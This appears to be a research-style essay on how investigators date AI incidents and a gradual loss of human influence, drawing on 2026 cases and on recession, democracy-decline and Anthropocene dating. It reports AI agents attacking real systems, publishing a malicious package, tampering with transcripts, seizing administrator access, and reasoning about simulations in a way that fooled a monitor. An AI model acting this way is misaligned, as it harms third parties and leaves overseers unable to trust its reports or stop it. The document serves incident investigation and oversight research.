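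The incidents of 2026 showed a different problem, in which a model treats real systems as part of a test and attacks them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation. They found that Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

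Such reasoning can mislead monitors as well as evaluators. Anthropic replayed several of its monitors on its own past incidents to see which would have caught them. Its new monitors that block actions in real time did well. But one type that reads a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Replays are an easy way to find such weaknesses. They are less useful for predicting how often a monitor will catch something new, since Anthropic built some of these monitors after learning what had happened.

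The obvious remedy is to add an alarm that doesn't rely on the model's explanation. A record of network traffic shows when an agent connected to an outside address, whatever the agent wrote about simulations. An investigator would still want the agent's reasoning to understand why it connected.

### What does a tripped alarm date?

An alarm gives a date only for the event it was set to detect. In the hypothetical hospital case, an alarm on new administrator accounts would have gone off on 9 March. It would not have shown that the agent had been storing passwords since 2 March, or that it would copy itself to unknown computers on 19 March. If the hospital had set the alarm to detect stored passwords instead, it would have gone off a week earlier.

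This matters less to the people who have to respond than it would to a historian. The alarm of 9 March would have come while switching off the agent still worked, seven days before the technician noticed anything and ten days before the copy.

A silent alarm can also help date a loss of control if staff test it. If they stage a forbidden action every Monday and the alarm goes off each time, a week with no other alarms is good evidence that no agent took that action in the way they staged it. When a real violation sets off the alarm, staff can place the first one between two known times. But unless they also tested the off switch, they won't know whether they could have shut the agent down during that week.

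## What can investigators establish afterwards?

Investigators can search surviving records for anything, including events that no alarm was set to detect. They usually want to know what happened and when, which system did it, why, and when people could last have stopped it. These questions get harder in roughly that order. A good log shows what happened almost directly. Investigators have to connect records from different organisations to trace an attack to a system, and experiment on the model to learn why it acted. Identifying the last chance to stop it means working out what would have happened if people had acted differently, which no log records.

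### What happened, and when?

The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. Greenblatt reports that they obtained about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript dated from 7 July or later, and only one came from before OpenAI rebuilt its server on 6 July. The investigators could therefore reconstruct one week in detail but couldn't establish when the behaviour began. The 26 June start date rests on OpenAI's statement that a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, and checking that statement was outside the investigators' remit.

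The investigators also had to find out how much evidence they were missing. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion steps it already knew about. The investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. A timeline based on them could have looked complete while leaving out most of the attack.

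For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for the message board's location and found 1,196 transcripts. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, step 110 would be dated 14:05. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is,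 because known times tend to cluster and errors are likely to be larger where they are sparse. Agents often learned the time only because they had internet access that OpenAI never meant them to have, so the breach made their actions easier to date.

An error of 12 seconds hardly affects the date of the attack, but larger errors can make discoveries appear in the wrong order. One estimate placed a falsified entry before the message board existed. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, the recorded time was wrong or the entry was misclassified.

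The records captured a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board. Occasionally an agent's working environment reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory and that part of its transcript. The investigators estimated this loss at 3 to 4 per cent of activity. Other transcripts broke off early. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that later found its own messages and didn't remember sending them.

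People could read only a small part of this material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents read them, and those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one did not say explicitly that a plainly malicious act was malicious. Their counts also depended on their instructions. At least 20 per cent of the agents under investigation showed interest in tampering with their transcripts by a strict criterion, and about 50 per cent did by looser criteria.

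The false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts may give the right time but the wrong action, so an entry might show that an agent did something at 15:20 but not what it did. The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their scan missed at least one case they knew about. Agents could also have altered the message board, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, they had administrator access to the computers it ran on. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board materially, but they can't rule it out. Hugging Face's own logs are valuable because an agent that wanted to hide an action from both companies would have had to alter two sets of records consistently.

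### What does a search prove if it finds nothing?

OpenAI's investigators knew which attack they were looking for, while Anthropic had to find out whether there had been one. Anthropic began its investigation on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and stopped all its own cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents it disclosed that month, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

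In August, before METR's outside inquiry had begun, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for it and found a fourth incident in a set that its own July search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates this incident to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The discovery moved the date of the earliest known incident from April to January and increased the longest delay before discovery from about three months to about seven. The July search had failed to select the right transcripts, and the first set that OpenAI gave its investigators had a similar problem.

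Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

| Stage | Examined | Found | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July review | 141,006 runs | 3 incidents, in 6 runs | 1 run in 23,500 |
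| Wider search, first scan | 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million flagged | 1.9%, or 1 in 52 |
| Wider search, review by Claude | 9.2 million transcripts | 4 incidents, in 7 runs | 1 in 1.3 million |

Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, or roughly 1/3,000 of the July rate. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which Claude had little reason to attack anyone, so the lower rate doesn't mean Claude is that much safer. The July figure is the better guide to hacking tests.

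How reassuring the empty result is depends on how good the search was. Suppose it recognises a serious incident with probability *s*, and *k* more incidents are hidden in the transcripts. If each has the same independent chance of escaping notice, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If *s* is 0.9, the search would miss a single hidden incident one time in ten. If there were three, it would miss them all only one time in a thousand. If *s* is 0.5, those chances rise to one in two and one in eight. An empty result is therefore much stronger evidence against many hidden incidents than against a single one.

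Anthropic's search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that *s* is high. But a search that recognised only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four also came from tests that the same outside partner had built, and Anthropic designed the wider search after it knew about them. Staff could measure *s* better by hiding varied examples among the transcripts. If they hid 100 and the search found every one, *s* would very probably be above 97 per cent for incidents of those kinds.

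The first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts because it found no sign of internet access in them. Those transcripts could include harm by a model that left no such signs, and a rogue deployment inside the company's data centre wouldn't need the internet. The search results therefore make it unlikely that Claude attacked many other outside systems in these runs. The results are much weaker evidence about a loss of control inside Anthropic, and they can't cover anything that Anthropic didn't store.

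### Which system did it?

A developer can usually tell from its own files which model acted, because it knows which model it started in each run. At OpenAI, investigators traced nearly all the activity to two models, though they could not exclude a small contribution from others.

The victims are in a much worse position. When Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, the two it could reach had not detected the activity. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 broke into one company's systems because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target in Claude's exercise. Inside, Claude found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", where "ctf" stands for capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which the player has to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left these accounts. If so, an investigator working only from the company's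 records would have to separate several intruders that behaved alike and may have come from different developers. The earliest suspicious entry might belong to a different system from the one that did the most damage.

### Why did it do it?

In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation, as the models' written reasoning often suggested. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real company.

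By September it had revised this diagnosis. It now found biased reasoning, in which models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The strongest evidence came from Claude Mythos 5, which planned to win its exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. At its 81st action, it wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next, it wrote that a real upload would be wrong, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials that gave Claude access to a security company's database.

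Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from this run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise the real internet but rarely did while it had a task to finish.

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that it might be. By action 250, about 15 per cent did, although the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. Across the whole run, the rate rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

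### Running the decision again

These answers still depend on the model's self-reports. In a resampling experiment, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue many times. If the change alters the model's behavior, they have learned something about what caused its original behavior.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
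| Mythos 5, committing to the PyPI plan | Signs that the internet is real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but went outside the sandbox about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5, during the same early stage | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |
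| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | Stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | A record showing that the company is years old | Acted against it in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7, at the same point | A notice that access is not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, nearly always only by reading |

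If Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, it should have become more cautious as its doubts grew. Instead, it expressed doubt and continued. Perhaps whether the target was real made little difference to its behaviour, or perhaps it would have abandoned its plan only if it were nearly certain. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but both count against the July account. The reminders also suggest a kind of momentum, because a few turns of the model's own activity weakened an instruction it would otherwise have followed.

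Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It correctly recognized that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack, so a notice withdrawing permission changed its behavior and more proof that the company was real did not.

The experiments also weaken the hopeful part of the July report. When Anthropic reran the newest model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43 per cent of the time, but if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The original transcript shows the exact action at which the model stopped, but this evidence suggests that it stopped largely by luck.

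Resampling shows what would change a model's behaviour, which is good evidence about its motives but only indirect evidence about its beliefs. The edited text may look artificial, and the model continues from a transcript that already contains its earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it. Other AI models also grade most of the results. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is reasonable, but written reasoning also misled Anthropic in July. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts about the simulation, which Anthropic treats as inconclusive.

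These experiments all require the model, and OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. The investigators' explanation of why the agents joined in therefore relies on what the agents wrote and did. This is mostly the kind of evidence that Anthropic had in July, though it helps that hundreds of agents acted for days in ways that fit the explanation.

Even two organisations with good access can disagree about causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the British tests, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because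 they detect that they are being tested.

METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its other recent work on Anthropic concerns different questions, but shows the limits outsiders can face. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An outside body can state a conclusion under such terms, but readers can't check the evidence for it. Greenblatt and the other investigators at OpenAI also knew that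 a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. They say this affected some judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

### When could people last have stopped it?

When a single run causes harm, investigators may be able to tell fairly clearly from the log when someone could still have prevented it. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and published its package around action 1,400. Ending the run before then would have prevented publication, but nobody was watching. Ending it afterwards would not have removed the package. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but the 15 systems had already installed it.

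In the January incident, the model tried to stop. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and gave the command to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software. It tried seven more times during the run. It also found a way onto the internet, broke into a third party's machine, and continued until it had used up its allowance of tokens. Investigators can date each failed attempt from the log, but they need an experiment to tell whether a working command would have prevented the attack. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its research model, which had also lost its target. In every run where the instructions let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns of finding the target gone.

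The Hugging Face attack is harder to judge. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Investigators can't tell from the log alone whether the lockout would have worked against the full group, or how much further the agents would have gone without the unexplained stop. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the investigators also couldn't judge when OpenAI's staff last had a good chance to intervene.

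### Which records would help?

A log dates actions inside the system it covers, but it can't date a change in a model's aims in the same way. Anthropic looked in its models' training for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In Mythos 5, mild forms of this reasoning appeared in 3.4 per cent of training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent late in training.

Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release did stand out. The company had trained two, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. It released the other, which employees found more usable, and now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The date of that decision must be on file, but it records when staff made a choice, which need not be when anything changed inside the model.

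Researchers can give every saved copy of a model the same tests to find the two copies between which a behaviour became common, as they did for the habits that Anthropic noticed in Mythos Preview. But the model may have acquired a new aim in that interval, or it may only have become capable enough to act on an old one, or worse at hiding it.

| Record | Interval it would narrow |
|---|---|
| The time of every action, in a log that agents can't alter | When each action happened, and in what order |
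| Every change to the settings of a test environment | When a route to the internet opened, which may be long before a model used it |
| Logs held by victims, cloud companies and software registries | When an agent first acted outside, and which agent it was |
| Frequent saved copies of each model, available for experiments | When its behaviour in tests changed |
| Each alert, who read it and what they decided | When staff knew enough to act |
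| The result of every shutdown drill | Between the last time people could stop the system and the first time they couldn't |

Records of shutdown drills give the most direct evidence about loss of control, since the other records mainly show what an AI did or what people knew, and when. All of these records have to be kept until someone looks at them. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

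Investigators could not use any of these records to date a loss of influence across a whole society. In the hypothetical finance ministry, a perfect log would list every forecast and payment to the second, and nearly all of them would look like competent work. It would not show officials forgetting how to draw up a budget, or banks coming to rely on the ministry's AI, because it would record only what the AI did.

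## How could a slow loss of human influence be dated?

To date the loss of influence at the invented finance ministry, someone would have to measure the ministers' influence itself every year and decide how large a fall counts as a loss. Economists, political scientists and geologists have all dated slow changes, using quite different methods.

### How economists date a recession

A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each US recession began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A downturn must be deep, widespread and lasting to some degree, but an extreme result on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee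 counted it because activity had fallen so far in so much of the economy.

A recession begins when activity passes its peak. To find the peak, the committee compares several measures, which often disagree. In its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, NBER gave these dates for the peak before the financial crisis:

| Measure | When it peaked |
|---|---|
| Gross domestic income, a quarterly measure | July–September 2007 |
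| Employment in a survey of households | November 2007 |
| Employment on company payrolls | December 2007 |
| Real personal income, excluding government transfers | December 2007 |
| Industrial production | January 2008 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 |

The committee chose December 2007, the month payroll employment peaked. It has no formula for weighing the measures, although NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* states that the committee has given the most weight to payroll employment and real income in recent decades.

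The announcement came on 1 December 2008, about twelve months after the peak. Since 1980 the committee has taken 4 to 12 months to announce a peak and 8 to 21 months to announce a trough, the low point at which a recession ends. It waits until new data are unlikely to change the date, and it has not changed one since NBER set it up in 1978. But this caution makes the dates nearly useless as warnings. The recessions that followed the peaks of July 1990 and February 2020 were over before the committee announced those peaks.

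Economies usually recover from recessions, so dating one late does little harm. But if people lost their influence permanently, a committee that waited for certainty before dating the loss would do so too late for anyone to prevent it.

NBER's dates also show whether economic activity is rising or falling, not how high it is. In the first months of a recession, the economy may still be close to its all-time high. A similar date for human influence would mark the start of its decline, when people might still have nearly as much influence as ever.

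### How political scientists date the decline of a democracy

Political scientists have a similar dispute over whether democracies end suddenly or gradually. According to Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation* (2023), some researchers treat the end of a democracy as a discrete event, while others study small changes along a scale. Maerz and colleagues combine the two approaches by identifying long episodes of decline, only some of which end in a breakdown of democracy.

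Their data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that scores countries every year from 0 to 1 on how democratic their elections and related freedoms are. They define an episode of decline with fixed thresholds:

- it starts in a year when the score falls by at least 0.01;
- it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10;
- it ends if the score then rises by 0.03 or more in a year or by 0.10 over five years, or if five years pass without another fall of at least 0.01.

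The small threshold gives an early starting date, and the large one removes false starts. But nobody can be sure of the starting date at the time. A country that loses 0.02 a year doesn't qualify until the fifth year, when the rule dates its decline back to the first year. The V-Dem Institute's *get_eps*, the guide to the software that applies the rule, explains that the five-year limit matches a typical electoral cycle.

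The breakdown of a democracy gets a separate date. To count as a breakdown, the country must fall below a minimum standard of democracy and then either abolish multiparty elections, hold an election that isn't free and fair, or stay below the standard for five years. In Turkey, the decline began in 2007 and democracy broke down in 2014. The decline may have begun even earlier, since Maerz and colleagues cite evidence that the governing party began intimidating journalists as soon as it came to power in 2002. In the terms used for AI incidents, 2007 is an onset date and 2014 a crossing date.

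Between 1900 and 2019, 84 democracies went through an episode of decline whose outcome is known, and 65 of them, or 77 per cent, broke down. That figure covers only declines that eventually reached 0.10. A first fall of 0.01 is much weaker evidence of a coming breakdown, because many such falls never grow that large and so are left out of the data.

### Why geologists rejected a start date

The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the time in which human activity has transformed the planet. In 2023 a working group of geologists asked to make it a formal epoch, which needs a single worldwide starting date. Smithsonian magazine reports that the group chose 1952, when scientists first measured fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The group picked the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada, which contains plutonium from such tests, as its reference point.

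The Anthropocene proposal needed 60 per cent of the votes on the responsible subcommission. According to the Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024), 12 members voted against it, 4 voted for it and 2 abstained. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS, 2024) approved the rejection on 20 March but expected people to go on using the term.

Critics doubted the date more than the human impact. One palaeontologist told the science magazine Eos that 80 years is "a drop in the ocean in geological terms". Another problem was that people had been clearing forests, farming and damming rivers for thousands of years, at different times in different places. *The Anthropocene as an Event, not an Epoch* (Gibbard, Walker and colleagues, 2022) proposed calling the Anthropocene an ongoing geological event instead.

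An event in this sense need not be sudden. The Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere, lasted about 300 million years. In *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval* (2024), Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues compare asking when the Anthropocene started to asking when the English language began, since a good case can be made for several beginnings but there was no exact moment. They accept that human impact grew dramatically from the mid-twentieth century, but treat this as an intensification of something already under way. The Hoover Dam, for example, was far larger than earlier dams but came out of centuries of dam-building.

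Supporters of the epoch object that an event with such loose boundaries is always open to reinterpretation. Martin Head, a vice-chair of the subcommission, told Eos that the vote had also broken the organisation's statutes. Nor were the people deciding neutral, since Philip Gibbard, who had a vote, and Stanley Finney, the secretary general of IUGS, had both co-written papers arguing for an event. Their views may well be right, but giving a date, or refusing to, settles little if the losing side doesn't accept the procedure.

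### What makes a date hold up?

Economists and V-Dem have an agreed measure, or at least an agreed set of measures. The geologists agreed on much of the evidence, including the plutonium, but not on what a starting date should mark, so better sediment samples would not have settled their disagreement.

A rule known in advance also helps, though it needn't be a formula. NBER's committee uses a fixed definition of a recession but relies on judgement to weigh each measure. This works because the committee has existed for decades, explains its decisions and has little to gain from choosing one month over another. Nobody has comparable standing to judge human influence, and AI companies and governments would have a strong interest in the answer. A rule with fixed thresholds, like V-Dem's, therefore seems safer.

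The date must also be open to correction. V-Dem's episodes can change when a new data release changes the scores. NBER would change a date it found to be wrong, but it prefers to wait to announce a date until it is unlikely to need revision. For AI, people could publish a provisional date early and a firmer one later, as long as they used the same rule for both. Otherwise they could move the date by choosing a new definition.

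### Labour's share of income

The easiest candidate marker to measure is workers' share of income, which should fall if AI replaces them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, in which pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income.

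These figures are sound, but they are poor evidence that people are losing influence to AI. Labour's share began falling long before today's AI systems. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the Bureau's figure for early 2000 as 63.9 per cent. Foreign competition, weaker unions, the market power of large companies and a very profitable year can all reduce labour's share. International Business Times points out that workers may be earning no less than before while profits grow faster. Labour's share could even fall while people kept their influence, if voters taxed AI companies heavily and decided how to spend the money.

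The Bureau also revises recent figures after publication. Hiring Lab reported a labour share of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, but Quartz (2026) later reported 53.7 for the same quarter. The 0.4-point revision is about as large as the average annual fall since 2000. Crosby gives 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, so the third quarter's 53.0 can be the lowest on record only if the Bureau has since revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

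Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and capital. This would track the loss of human influence more directly, but somebody would have to decide how much of a company's revenue came from its AI and how much from its staff, brand and machines.

### Decisions without human review

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. A count of formal approvals would be easy to collect, but it would miss officials who approve everything. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard for gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy and culture, but these can have a similar weakness. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that a programmer who uses AI to write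 all their code hasn't necessarily lost any power, and may be able to build things they never could before.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations. The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the recommendations are. If an AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of its errors, they will override it in about

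*e* × *c*

of all cases, leaving aside the times they override it by mistake. Suppose the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its errors, so they override it in 8 per cent of cases. A few years later the rate is 1.6 per cent. The AI may now be wrong only 2 per cent of the time, with reviewers as alert as ever. Or it may be wrong as often as before, with reviewers catching 16 per cent of its errors. The override rate is the same in both cases.

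The forum post suggests separating them by sending reviewers cases they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. This measures *c* directly, but it works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. A commenter adds that the test can't detect an official who spots a problem but stays silent for fear of liability.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about private decisions too. It studied real conversations with AI assistants and found that some people appeared to follow complete AI-written scripts word for word when making personal decisions. In data from users' feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time. The study does not establish why. People may have become more dependent, or different people may have started sending feedback.

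### Who can decide the outcome?

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make a more formal proposal in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They observe that this kind of erosion has no widely accepted metrics, and borrow one from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing with each other, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many people and AI systems they contain.

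In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, the smallest group that can win. There are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of the ten consists entirely of people, but those three can still win any vote by agreeing. If an AI system replaces a third person, the remaining people can no longer win a vote alone, while the three AI systems can. The third replacement has a date, and it matters more than the first two when influence is measured by whether people can win a vote without AI support.

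The finance ministry's AI, however, influenced budgets without ever having a vote, because its forecasts shaped which ones ministers were willing to consider. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and Boudreaux regards it as the subtlest way to lose influence because people don't see the options the AI has left out. To detect it, a researcher could ask a separate team to draw up its own list of options, then count how many never reached the ministers.

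The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictatorship would also fit that description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether organisations could restore human decision-making, which their count of votes alone would not show.

### Could people switch it off, or change its course?

If switching off an AI system would do great harm, people depend on it, but dependence is different from a loss of influence. Switching off a country's electricity would be ruinous, yet people still decide how much to generate and what to charge for it. The harm from a shutdown is a natural measure of whether people could take back the AI's work, but it could also grow simply because the AI had become more useful.

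A drill is more informative than a dollar estimate. If officials switch off the AI without warning for a week, they learn which services stop and how long staff take to restore them. Drills can also mislead, because staff may rehearse for them or a ministry may hire people only to pass them.

The most direct test is whether human instructions still change outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how well democratic mechanisms influence results, and how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. But laws can become more complex without AI, and AI may help people understand them.

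Comparing instructions with outcomes is not enough either, because ministers who ask only for what the AI has already recommended will always get what they ask for. A ministry could instead pick 100 towns, tell its AI to favour road repairs in a random half and care homes in the other half, and compare spending a year later. If the two halves spent the same, the instruction made no difference, though the cause might be a shortage of builders or a legal limit on local budgets. The experiment would also test only small decisions. An AI system might follow every instruction about road repairs and still leave ministers unable to change the whole budget, as happened in 2036.

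### An invented index

Suppose a government chooses another ministry that relies on AI and tests it every year. It plants errors in the AI's work, and the share that officials catch is the review score. It also holds 50 surprise drills with the AI switched off, and the share in which staff manage the work themselves is the fallback score. The index is the average of the two scores. All the numbers below are invented.

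| Year | Review | Fallback | Index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | – |
| 2028 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| 2029 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 2030 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| 2031 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| 2032 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| 2033 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 2034 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

With V-Dem's thresholds, the decline starts in 2028, when the index first falls by 0.01. The total fall from the 2027 level reaches 0.10 in 2032, so the government learns when the decline began four years after it started. Other reasonable choices give other dates.

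| Weight on review and fallback | First fall required | Onset | Total fall reaches 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.01 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.02 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.04 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.01 | 2031 | 2033 |

Someone who defines influence mainly as the staff's ability to work without the AI would date the decline from 2031, since fallback didn't change until then. Someone who defines it as supervision would choose 2028, though both accept every number in the first table.

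Small corrections to the data can also change the dates. If the government later found that officials had caught 88.2 per cent of planted errors in 2028 instead of 88 per cent, the fall that year would be 0.009. The onset would move to 2029, and the total fall would not reach 0.10 until 2033.

V-Dem's rule also has a serious gap for anyone studying gradual disempowerment. If the index fell by 0.009 every year, no year would meet the threshold for a start. After twenty years the index would have lost 0.18, nearly twice the total that V-Dem requires, but this would not count as a decline under the rule. Labour's share of income in the United States comes close to this pattern. It has fallen by almost 11 percentage points since early 2000, or 0.11 on V-Dem's scale, but by an average of 0.004 a year. A better rule for slow losses would also start an episode when the total fall over, say, five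 years reached 0.03.

### Is such a date too precise?

Any single date taken from an index, such as 2031, looks more objective than it is, because the index turns uncertain judgements into figures with two decimal places and the date partly reflects somebody's choice of weights. In the invented ministry, the fallback score fell from 0.80 to 0.76 in 2031 because staff passed 38 drills out of 50 instead of 40. If their true ability had stayed at 80 per cent, luck alone would typically move the count by about three drills either way, so the fall might not reflect any real decline.

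By 2034 staff passed only 27 drills, which luck could hardly explain. The later figures show that staff got worse, but not that the decline began in 2031 rather than a year earlier or later. Similarly, meeting V-Dem's large threshold is good evidence that a decline happened, but the exact starting year still depends on one small fall.

A government can answer much of the objection by publishing the scores, the rule and the dates that other reasonable rules would give. The V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* software similarly lets users change the thresholds and see which episodes move or disappear. For the invented ministry, the result to report is an onset between 2028 and 2032. This range covers only the rules that somebody tried, so it is not a statistical margin of error. Adding wages to the index could move the onset back by decades.

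Without measurements, people would still argue about whether the ministry was losing control, but they would have no agreed evidence that could prove either side wrong. Drill results could provide that evidence. If staff were still passing 40 out of 50 drills in 2034, anyone who had predicted a collapse in their skills would have to admit a mistake.

Averaging creates a worse problem than the decimal places. If officials caught every planted error but staff failed every drill, the officials would know exactly what was wrong but be unable to do the work themselves. The index would still be 0.50, which looks like moderate control. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, and a government could similarly set a separate minimum for each score. If the ministry had to pass at least 36 of 50 drills, it would first fail in 2032, regardless of how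 much weight review received.
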